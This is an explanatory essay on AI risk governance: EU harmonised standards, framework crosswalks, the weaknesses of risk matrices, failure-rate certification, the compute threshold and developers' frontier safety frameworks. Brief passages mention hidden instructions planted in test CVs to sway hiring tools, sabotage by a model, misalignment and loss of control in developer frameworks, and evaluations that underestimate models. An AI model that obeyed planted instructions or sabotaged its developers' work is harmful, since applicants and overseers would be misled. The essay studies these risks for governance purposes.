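Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into detailed technical requirements. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has published the Commission's account of how these standards are written and approved. The Commission asks one or more of the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write the standard, then reviews it. If the review is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

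A provider that follows a standard on this list gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks the system breaks the law has to show why. The European Commission states in its request for AI standards that the presumption applies only to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof".

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and began to apply on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a suite of standards for organisations that provide AI systems.

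EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have documented procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting. Tool A's provider could use the standard to show that it has these procedures, but not that the tool is accurate enough under Article 15. The Commission's original 2023 request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but by October 2026 only quality management had a standard in the Official Journal.

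ISO/IEC 42001 does not fill the gap. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the international standard was not fully aligned with the Act. The European organisations therefore wrote their own quality management standard.

How these standards are written is also in dispute. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness from the organisations that write them. People drafting a standard on accuracy or bias may have to decide what the Act means by an "appropriate" level. That choice affects applicants as well as software companies, but rejected applicants are unlikely to have a seat on a technical committee.

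### Where mappings between the frameworks mislead

A provider that deals with NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act will want to avoid doing the same work three times. Consultants, researchers and NIST have published "crosswalks", tables that match each item in one framework with items in another. Dhiman accepts that the three overlap a lot. Under all of them, organisations have to manage risk throughout a system's life, document their work, provide for human oversight and pay attention to suppliers. But a crosswalk can give the impression that satisfying one framework satisfies the others.

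The risk assessment row in Dhiman's table matches Article 9 of the Act with NIST's Map and Measure functions and clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001. Article 9 and clause 6.1 do both call for risk assessments, but an assessment that satisfies clause 6.1 may not satisfy Article 9. For example, Tool A's provider could satisfy clause 6.1 by assessing AI risks across the whole company and concluding that theft of its source code matters most. That would not satisfy Article 9, which requires an assessment of Tool A that covers the rights of applicants.

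A row for risk treatment could be even more misleading. Under ISO 31000, an organisation may share a risk through insurance, and NIST also accepts transferring a risk as a response. Suppose Tool A's provider buys a policy that covers discrimination claims. The provider has treated its own financial risk, but the tool still finds only 22 of the 40 strong candidates with career breaks. Buying the policy does not help the provider meet its duty under Article 9 to reduce the risk to those candidates through design.

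The frameworks also differ in legal status. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence that a system complies with the law, and warns that doing so could make a company liable. His paper describes the Act's harmonised standards as still to come, but EN 18286 has since been published. His warning still applies to ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission has not given that standard the same status.

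The frameworks can give different results for the same system. Tool B is high-risk under the Act, but an employer that measures the tool's risks under NIST's framework might find the remaining risk modest. Dhiman recommends recording both results instead of averaging them or keeping only the favourable one.

Dhiman proposes a single register that links each control to the legal article, ISO clause and NIST outcome it serves, and to the evidence for it. One bias test of Tool A could then serve all three purposes, as long as the register also lists what each framework requires beyond the test. He illustrates the scheme with a system for reading medical scans and another for credit scoring, but has not tried it in real organisations. The register could spare a provider a lot of duplicate paperwork, though readers would still need the test report to find out how well the tool performed.

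### An audit of three guidance documents

A provider that follows guidance faithfully also depends on the quality of that guidance. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) presents a security audit of NIST's framework, the EU's ALTAI checklist and a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. Five researchers separately read each document line by line and noted every recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They then compared notes and discarded the items they could not agree on.

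The researchers rated the probability of each concern from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection that favoured the most serious concerns, and a concern in the selection needed the support of at least three of them. The final list contained 136:

| Cause | NIST | ALTAI | UK toolkit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process not defined well enough | 32 | 19 | 9 | 60 |
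| Ambiguous wording | 20 | 5 | 8 | 33 |
| Weak protection of data | 16 | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Control that nobody could enforce | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| **Total** | **78** | **28** | **30** | **136** |

Many of the concerns are about vagueness. The researchers object, for example, that NIST refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them and to "regular tracking" without saying how often. An employer could test Tool A once a year, leaving eleven monthly updates untested, and still describe its tracking as regular.

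The five researchers agreed closely, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is good evidence that they had the same idea of what counts as a concern, but it does not show that the concerns lead to real attacks, because the audit did not compare organisations that follow the guidance with those that don't.

The audit's percentages are much less reliable than its counts. It reports that 69 per cent of the risks it identified in NIST's framework remain unaddressed, compared with 75 per cent for ALTAI and 80 per cent for the UK toolkit. But the audit's formula calculates the share of concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high. This measures how serious the concerns are, not how many would remain after an organisation had followed the guidance.

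The figures also do not match the ratings. In the detailed results, 49 of NIST's 78 concerns (63 per cent) have one of the two top ratings, as do 17 of ALTAI's 28 (61 per cent) and 19 of the UK toolkit's 30 (63 per cent). That would make the three documents almost equal. Elsewhere the audit gives NIST's figure as 56 per cent.

Another score depends only on the number of causes under which there are concerns, because it averages shares that add up to 1. ALTAI has concerns under three causes and scores 0.33, while the other two have concerns under four and score 0.25. ALTAI's higher score is therefore not evidence that its weaknesses are more concentrated.

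In the review of governance frameworks discussed earlier, Finch and Butt write that ALTAI overlooks 69 per cent of security vulnerabilities. In this audit, the 69 per cent figure is for NIST, so if they took it from here, they attributed it to the wrong document.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not estimate how many problems they had missed, assumed that organisations would follow each document perfectly and in isolation, and relied on their own judgement of risk. They also accept that ALTAI and the UK toolkit have purposes other than security. The totals are hard to compare because a longer document has more sentences in which to find problems.

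There is still good evidence that the guidance is often vague enough to follow in more than one way. Two providers of the hiring tools could both say "we followed NIST on security" after doing very different work. One might try hundreds of hidden instructions in test CVs, while the other might check its passwords and servers and report the results under the same heading without testing any CVs.

### Sound processes and poor systems

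The employer chose Tool A because of its first criterion, finding 80 per cent of strong candidates overall. A defender of these frameworks could fairly call a process with such a poor criterion unsound, but an auditor could not easily apply that test. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have risk criteria, and NIST expects it to determine its risk tolerance, but neither sets a level for hiring tools. An employer with a badly chosen criterion and perfect records could meet both.

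A better defence is that test results go out of date. The 55 per cent figure applies to one version of Tool A and one set of old applications. If the provider updates the tool every month during a two-year contract, a single test covers one version out of about two dozen. Tool B changes less, but its applicants change too. If most of them start writing their CVs with AI, phrases that once distinguished strong candidates may appear in every application. The test therefore has to be repeated, and the purpose of a management system is to give someone the time, money and responsibility to do so.

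This defence shows that a process is necessary, but not that it is enough. Suppose Tool A's provider retests every release and checks only the overall result. After an update, the tool finds 154 of the 160 strong candidates without career breaks, up from 148, and 16 of the 40 with them, down from 22. The total is still 170 out of 200, so the provider reports 85 per cent again and sees no reason to act. The process has worked as designed, but the share of strong candidates with career breaks that the tool finds has fallen from 55 to 40 per cent.

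A certificate is therefore more useful for a tool that changes often, but only if the provider repeats the right tests. An employer that wanted to use Tool A could require the provider by contract to rerun the employer's test before each update, report the results separately for people with and without career breaks, and keep the old version available if either figure fell below an agreed minimum.

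## Estimating how likely and how severe a harm is

NIST and ISO both expect an organisation to judge how likely and how severe each harm is, but neither prescribes a method. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. A matrix is quick to fill in and easy to explain, but it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The likelihood and severity of harms from AI are also unusually difficult to estimate.

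### How a risk matrix works

An analyst divides likelihood and severity into bands, typically three to eight of each, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. The bands form a grid, and each cell gets a score. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *General aviation policy framework appendix B* numbers the five bands on each side from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers, so scores range from 1 for a rare harm with a very low impact to 25 for an almost certain harm with a very high impact.

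The organisation usually gives each range of scores a colour. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, explains that green means acceptable, yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible", and red means the organisation must act.

These scores stand in for expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. To see how well they do so, suppose that likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, in five equal bands. An employer estimates two harms from a hiring tool:

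| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of applicants' data | 0.21 (band 2) | 0.41 (band 3) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.086 |
| Unfair rejection | 0.39 (band 2) | 0.39 (band 2) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.152 |

The leak gets the higher score, although the expected loss from unfair rejection is almost twice as large. If the employer colours scores up to 4 green and scores from 5 to 12 yellow, it will address the leak and accept the unfair rejections. The ranking is wrong because the leak is just above the bottom of its bands, while unfair rejection is just below the top of its bands.

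In many matrices, each band covers values ten times larger than the band before. This suits harms of very different sizes, but the Ministry of Defence points out that the risk within a single cell can vary by a factor of 100. Multiplying the band numbers also gives misleading scores. A harm in band 1 for likelihood and band 5 for severity has about the same expected loss as a harm in band 3 for both, yet the products are 5 and 9. A shipping matrix that the Ministry reproduces adds the band numbers instead, which gives 6 in both cases.

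### When a matrix is worse than guessing

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that such errors are common. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. Different users can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because they must interpret the categories themselves.

The worst results occur when severity and likelihood are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe harms are the less likely ones. Cox's example is a matrix with two bands on each side. Suppose that the bands meet at 0.5 and that the likelihood of every harm is 0.75 minus its severity:

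| Severity | Likelihood | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.09 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |

With these numbers, every harm rated "medium" has a smaller expected loss than every harm rated "low". An employer who always dealt with the medium harm first would choose wrongly every time, while tossing a coin would be right half the time.

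Negative correlation is common in practice. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect it wherever people have already worked to make serious harms rarer. They tested Cox's concern on twelve infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. The correlation was strongly negative (−0.81), but the matrix still put the low and medium risks in the right order. They found a reversal only after adding four artificial data points based on the pattern in the real ones. However, the "low" category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

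This was one small data set with no infections in the top two risk categories, so it cannot show how often reversals happen elsewhere. The researchers recommend continuing to use risk matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them.

Better colouring prevents some of the errors. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the rules Cox derived. Every red risk should be larger than every green one, and a small increase in likelihood and severity should not turn green directly into red. Cells with similar expected losses should also share a colour, at least at the extremes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours satisfies all these rules. It makes the top right cell red, the left column and bottom row green, and the rest yellow. No colouring removes every error, because lines of equal expected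 loss are curved and cell edges are straight.

This colouring makes any harm in the lowest likelihood band green, however severe it is. Many people would object to that, but they would be objecting to expected loss itself as a measure of risk. Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that risk also depends on how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome, and that colours chosen by anyone else are meaningless. That argument works better for a firm that risks its own money than for an employer whose applicants bear the harm.

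A matrix is still useful for deciding roughly which issues need attention first. The Ministry of Defence recommends it for this purpose, but not for checking whether a system meets a numerical target. It also warns about splitting one risk into several. For example, Tool A's provider could list low rankings for returning mothers, for carers and for people who have been ill as three separate risks. Each would look less likely than the single risk that the tool ranks people with career breaks too low, and all three might be rated green.

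### Why AI makes both estimates difficult

Records of AI failures are sparse compared with the years of maintenance records that analysts can use to estimate how often a common machine part breaks. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, notes that traditional databases of software vulnerabilities do not track how often AI systems produce biased or invented results. He classified 133 incidents from less than six months of 2025, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Misuse accounted for 61 per cent of them and unreliable outputs for 27 per cent.

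Few of the incidents involved bias or gradual loss of accuracy, which Huwyler attributes to companies not disclosing such failures. Failures of hiring tools are especially likely to be missing from the records, because rejected applicants rarely learn what the software did. Even a complete list of incidents would not give the probability of harm, since nobody knows how many times people used the systems without harm.

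Past failure rates also become less relevant whenever a tool or its use changes. When data are lacking, assessors rely on judgement. Wall reports that people tend to treat probabilities below about 5 per cent as zero, but for an employer with 10,000 applicants, a 3 per cent chance of being unfairly rejected affects about 300 people.

Different kinds of harm have no common unit of severity. The Ministry of Defence allows a single matrix for different kinds of loss only if the analyst can express them in shared terms, such as money. An unfair rejection is hard to value in euros or to compare with a loss of privacy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, used a five-level severity scale for 24 kinds of AI risk. The researchers tested the scale on six experts and adjusted it, but still describe some imprecision as unavoidable when one scale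 covers so many kinds of harm.

*AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes ranking harms as minor, moderate or severe without saying how far apart the ranks are. This avoids inventing a unit, but it means the ranks cannot be multiplied. If 4 means only "worse than 2" and not "twice as bad", a product such as 3 × 4 has no clear meaning. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) adds that ranks are too coarse for an analyst to detect, and therefore correct for, a correlation between likelihood and severity.

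Some AI developers multiply such scores anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer whose framework multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability" to get a score between 1 and 64. The reviewers rated the framework 0 per cent on how precisely it defines its method, because they could not tell how the developer arrived at the numbers it multiplied.

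### What the AI Act means by risk

The AI Act also defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) found no method for calculating risk in the official documents, from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines. Article 9 still requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate risks, and the Commission must compare risks before it adds a use to the high-risk list. They also show that "probability", "severity" and "combination" can each have several meanings.

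The probability of a harm depends on which event the analyst chooses. Suppose a hiring tool has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing an applicant's health information each time it processes an application. If it processes 5,000 applications in a year, the chance of at least one exposure is about 99 per cent. The provider could correctly report a probability of 0.1 per cent per application, while a critic could correctly report 99 per cent for the year.

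The estimate also depends on how the analyst treats missing data. If nobody has recorded a harm, an analyst who relies only on observed frequencies will estimate its probability as zero, while one who starts from a prior assumption about how often such harms occur will get a figure above zero. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a provider could deliberately collect little data and then report no risk. They call this kind of manipulation "risk hacking" and recommend calculating the probability under several interpretations.

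Severity is even harder to estimate when the harm is to fundamental rights. A loss of privacy may leave no visible trace, and the person affected may consider it more serious than an outsider would. The Commission concluded in 2021 that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts do sometimes award money for violations of these rights. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had transferred unlawfully. Gasiola and colleagues think assessors can at least rank how seriously different systems interfere with rights, partly by studying how courts have weighed one right against another.

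The most obvious way to combine the two is expected loss, added up over all the possible harms:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Expected loss is the probability of a harmful event, P(E), multiplied by its severity, s(E). The weakness of this measure is that a very small probability can cancel out a very large severity. Suppose a leak of every applicant's health records has a severity of 1,000 and a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, while a late reply to an applicant has a severity of 1 and a probability of 0.9. Their expected losses are 0.1 and 0.9, so a regulator that acted only on expected losses above 0.5 would deal with the late reply and ignore the leak.

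A "severity-first" regulator would instead set a minimum severity and estimate probabilities only for harms above it. With a minimum of 100, it would examine the leak and ignore the late reply. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies this approach, because some of its bans apply however unlikely the harm is. They combine it with a balancing test that also counts the benefits of a system's purpose and the costs of regulating the system.

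In their reading, a high-risk use can move to a lower class if its probability of harm is low. This fits the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines poorly, because their exemptions depend mainly on what task a system performs. The approach also cannot distinguish between the two hiring tools by itself. Losing an interview unfairly is equally serious with either tool, so both would pass the severity test. The regulator would still need to know how often each tool causes that harm.

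### Certifying a maximum failure rate

Even with an agreed calculation, someone would have to decide how much risk is too much. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that neither the AI Act nor NIST's framework puts a number on "acceptable risk". In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They propose a certificate for AI systems that keeps the choice of a limit separate from the test:

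1. A public authority sets the highest failure rate it will tolerate, and announces it in advance. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, because it is a judgement about values that engineers cannot make alone.
2. Regulators and the developer define the variations in input that the certificate will cover. For a hiring tool, these might be changes in the layout of a CV.
3. The developer takes a random sample of inputs that the system handles correctly, and makes many slightly altered copies of each.
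4. It runs the copies through the system and records how much confidence the system places in the most likely wrong answer.
5. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. If they do, it uses the curve to estimate how often an altered copy would cause a failure.
6. It averages the estimates and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes only if the result is no higher than the tolerated rate.

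The certificate guarantees, at a stated level of confidence, that the system's failure rate within the agreed range of inputs is below the limit. The tester does not need access to the system's internals, so an outside body could repeat the test.

A simpler test that only counts failures shows the logic. Suppose the authority tolerates a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, where a failure means that changing an application's layout changes whether the applicant gets an interview. For each test, the tester picks a random application and a random layout change. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of passing n independent tests would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. If a tool passes all 2,995 tests, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. If the plan allowed one failure, it would need about 4,740 tests.

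The tests must be independent, so 2,995 versions of the same ten CVs would not be enough. They must also resemble the applications the tool will receive. Suppose the tool fails on 1 in 100,000 conventional CVs and on 1 in 20 CVs made with a new phone app. If nobody used the app at the time of the test, the tool would have a 97 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 tests. Once a fifth of applicants used the app, the overall failure rate would be about 1 per cent, ten times the limit, although the tool had not changed. Levy and Perl accept that a significant change in the inputs invalidates the certificate, and require a new test after any significant update.

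Their method also has practical problems. The margin in step 6 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which works for almost any distribution but gives a very wide margin. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent requires about 1.5 million sampled inputs, even if the estimated rate is zero. Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic braking system for cars and a limit of one in a billion, which would require more than two billion billion images at 99 per cent confidence. They describe the example as a proof of concept and report no test results for it.

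Another weakness is that the method's formal guarantee holds only if the results follow a bell curve. Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1 per cent of the exact answer on small neural networks. But when researchers introduced typing errors into text for language models, the results often did not follow the curve. A hiring tool that reads CVs could have the same problem.

The certificate does not cover fairness, explanations or deliberate attacks, so it would not show whether instructions hidden in a CV could affect a tool's ranking. A tool that ranked women with career breaks too low in every layout could also pass the layout test. A certificate on layout would still give the employer useful evidence about one difference between Tools A and B.

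### Whether CORTEX repairs the matrix

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, keep the matrix and add further layers to it. They sorted more than 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database into 29 groups, such as discriminatory outcomes and leaks of personal data. Each group gets a likelihood from 0 to 5, based on how many incidents it contains compared with the others, and an impact score of up to 5. A formula turns these into a value between 0 and 1:

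U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

L and I are likelihood and impact, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and k sets how steep the curve is. The worked examples use k = 3. The final score adds five other ratings:

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C stands for the sensitivity of the context, G for the level of regulation and oversight, T for technical exposure, E for exposure to the outside world, and R for the risk that remains after safeguards. A score of 0.85 or more is "critical", 0.70 to 0.84 is "high" and 0.50 to 0.69 is "moderate".

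With the default ratings for recruitment software, the five additions contribute 0.53. Applying the formula to the leak and the unfair rejection from the matrix example, and to two other cases, gives these results:

| Harm | Likelihood × impact | U | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.950 | 0.863 | Critical |
| Leak of applicants' data | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.513 | 0.710 | High |
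| Unfair rejection | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.381 | 0.663 | Moderate |
| Any harm with a likelihood of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.530 | Moderate |

The ranking error remains because U depends only on the product of likelihood and impact, so it always keeps the order that the matrix produced. The leak even ends up in a higher tier than the unfair rejection, although its expected loss is smaller.

The curve makes the most serious combinations stand out less, although Muhammad and colleagues say it makes them stand out more. Raising the product from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041.

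The additions create a new problem because, like Canada's questionnaire, CORTEX adds up points for different things. A harm with zero likelihood still counts as a moderate risk in recruitment. Stricter oversight also raises the risk score by increasing G, so a provider of hiring software could get a higher score by having an outside auditor certify its management of the system.

The likelihoods have the same gaps as the incident records. "Feedback loop abuse", for example, has three recorded incidents and a likelihood of 0, but outsiders would rarely notice a hiring tool learning from its own past decisions.

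The last layer is a simulation that recalculates the score many times, varying likelihood and impact by up to 10 per cent. For discriminatory outcomes in a general-purpose assistant, the median score was 0.769, and 90 per cent of the scores were below about 0.783. This narrow range shows only that small errors in the inputs have small effects. If the assessors could not tell whether the likelihood was 1 or 5, the score could be from 0.595 to 0.770.

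CORTEX has some advantages over a plain matrix. It accounts for where people use a system, so discriminatory outcomes score higher for recruitment software than for a general assistant. An employer could also use its catalogue of more than 120 specific weaknesses, including gender bias in rankings, as a checklist when identifying risks.

It is much less useful for choosing between the hiring tools. With the default ratings and likelihoods taken from the incident database, Tools A and B get the same score for discriminatory outcomes. The employer could replace the database figures with its own test results, in which Tool A missed 45 per cent of strong candidates with career breaks and Tool B missed 23 per cent. If the likelihood scale is divided into five equal bands, Tool A gets a likelihood of 3 and Tool B gets 2. With an impact of 5, their scores are 0.822 and 0.775, so both are still rated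 "high" risk, although Tool A missed almost twice as many of these candidates.

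## Assessing general-purpose models and agents

To estimate how often a system causes harm, an analyst has to know what people use it for. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer never sees most of the products that other companies build on it.

Suppose the providers of Tools A and B both license the same model. Tool A's provider trained it further on old CVs and lets it rank applicants directly. Tool B's provider only lets it check each application against criteria and report what it finds. The tools treat applicants differently because of these choices, so even an excellent assessment of the model would not help the employer choose between them. But tests of the two tools would not show whether the model could help someone attack a computer network.

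### Why classes based on use fit badly

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's risk class depends largely on its intended purpose. By that test, a model with thousands of possible uses would belong to every class or to none. Putting it in every class would make a company that used it to edit letters meet the rules for hiring software, while putting it in none would mean nobody had to test the abilities that all its uses share. A flaw in the model can also affect many products at once. If the model rates applicants lower for career breaks, every hiring tool built on it may do the same, and each provider would have to discover the problem separately.

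Agents are even harder to classify. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and using tools such as a web browser or an email account. If an employer told an agent to fill a vacancy, it could search for candidates, read their social media, reject some and write to others, although the employer chose only the goal. Another agent, told to clear a full mailbox, might start ranking the job applications it found there. Ranking applicants is on the Act's high-risk list, but neither the provider nor the employer intended the agent to do it. Mistakes can also build up over a long task, so agents need their own reliability measures.

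### The computing threshold in the AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Their providers must generally keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers have extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that harm from the models' advanced capabilities could spread widely through the products built on them.

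According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model legally counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two decimal numbers).

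A common rule of thumb shows how large that is. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word in the training text):

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the threshold. Training a model with 120 billion parameters on the same amount of text would take about 1.08 × 10²⁵, slightly above it.

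A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Act's recitals expect providers to know in advance, because training takes considerable planning. A provider can also contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. If the model stays in the class, the provider has four extra duties:

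- evaluate the model, including with tests that try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model against theft and other security threats

These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers for breaching them a year later.

### Risk assessment under the Code of Practice

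Providers can show that they comply by following the 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sets out its main risk measures in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In outline, a provider works through these steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider looks for others by considering what the model can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to.
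2. **Write scenarios.** For each risk, the provider describes how the harm could come about.
3. **Analyse the risks.** It tests the model, including with open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and combines the results with other evidence.
4. **Compare them with set limits.** The provider needs clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable risk. It adds a safety margin in case its estimates are wrong or its safeguards fail.
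5. **Decide.** If the risk is too high, the provider adds safeguards and assesses it again, or does not go ahead.

This assessment is much closer to an estimate of risk than a classification by purpose is. It covers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, so two equally capable models could get different results. But the provider still sets the thresholds, as it does for high-risk systems under Article 9. Unfair hiring is also not one of the four fixed risks. A provider could add it, because systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, but that depends on the provider's own search for further risks.

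### Why computing power is a weak proxy

According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. Applying it doesn't require prior agreement on what counts as a dangerous ability. A developer can calculate the figure before anyone has tested the model, and an authority can check it against records.

Computation is only a rough guide to ability, however, and the relationship changes as methods improve. Suppose better training methods each year halve the computation needed for a given level of ability. If a model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, an equally capable model would take only 5 × 10²⁴ two years later, and the presumption would not apply to it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) makes this objection and adds two others, concerning distillation and reinforcement learning.

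Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with little training of its own, so the computation used to train it can understate its ability. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly address this problem when determining whether a model is general-purpose, because they also count the computation used to train the larger model. That figure may be hard to find if a developer has distilled a competitor's model.

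Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, can make a model more capable with comparatively little extra computation. It can also teach a model to reason at length before it answers. Each answer then takes more computation, which isn't counted in the training total.

The training total also does not measure safeguards. Removing every filter that stops a model from helping with cyberattacks would make the model more dangerous without changing the total.

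The Commission can adjust the threshold, and it can designate a model that falls below it. The criteria it considers, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, computation, test results and the number of business users. The crudeness of the threshold matters little for the models it catches, because real tests follow. But someone has to notice a model below the threshold before the Commission can designate it, so some of these models may never have those tests.

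### How developers' own frameworks work

Several developers had written frameworks for dangerous abilities before the law required any. They follow a chain of five steps, which might work like this for cyberattacks:

1. **Dangerous capability.** The developer decides that the ability to break into computer networks could lead to severe harm.
2. **Threshold.** It describes the level of ability at which its normal safeguards would no longer be enough.
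3. **Evaluation.** It tests whether the model has reached that level.
4. **Safeguard.** If so, it restricts who can use the model, monitors for misuse and protects the model more strongly against theft.
5. **Decision.** Someone decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for the developer to release the model or continue training it.

The main documents from the three leading developers are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's comparison.

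| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Abilities covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by the model; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
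| Levels | Separate thresholds for each ability | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical |
| Harm to prevent | The most extreme, such as threats to humanity's survival | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe" and "significant" harm, without figures |

The abilities listed for Anthropic come from version 3.2. The company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons a month later.

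A threshold can be fairly specific. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is met when an improvement as large as the one between two of its earlier models, o1 and o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. If such an improvement took ten months in 2024, it would now have to take two months.

In an updated post, Google DeepMind (2025) says it introduced its tracked levels on 17 April 2026. These levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant, before it reaches the critical level. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups or other non-state attackers, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

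Determining whether a model has crossed a threshold is harder than defining the threshold. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) explains that it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below a threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is a sensible response to this doubt.

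Testers can also underestimate a model. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model that fails such a test may still have the ability being tested.

Company leaders usually make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the leadership may decide without the group, and a board committee can review the decision. Outsiders may judge the same model differently. When Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days, citing national security.

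### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, firmly committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

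The company's main reason was a collective-action problem. If one careful developer stops while its competitors continue, dangerous models still get built, and the careful developer has less influence over how the industry handles them. Critics can answer that the promise mattered most when competitors continued, because a company doesn't need a promise to do what its competitors are also doing.

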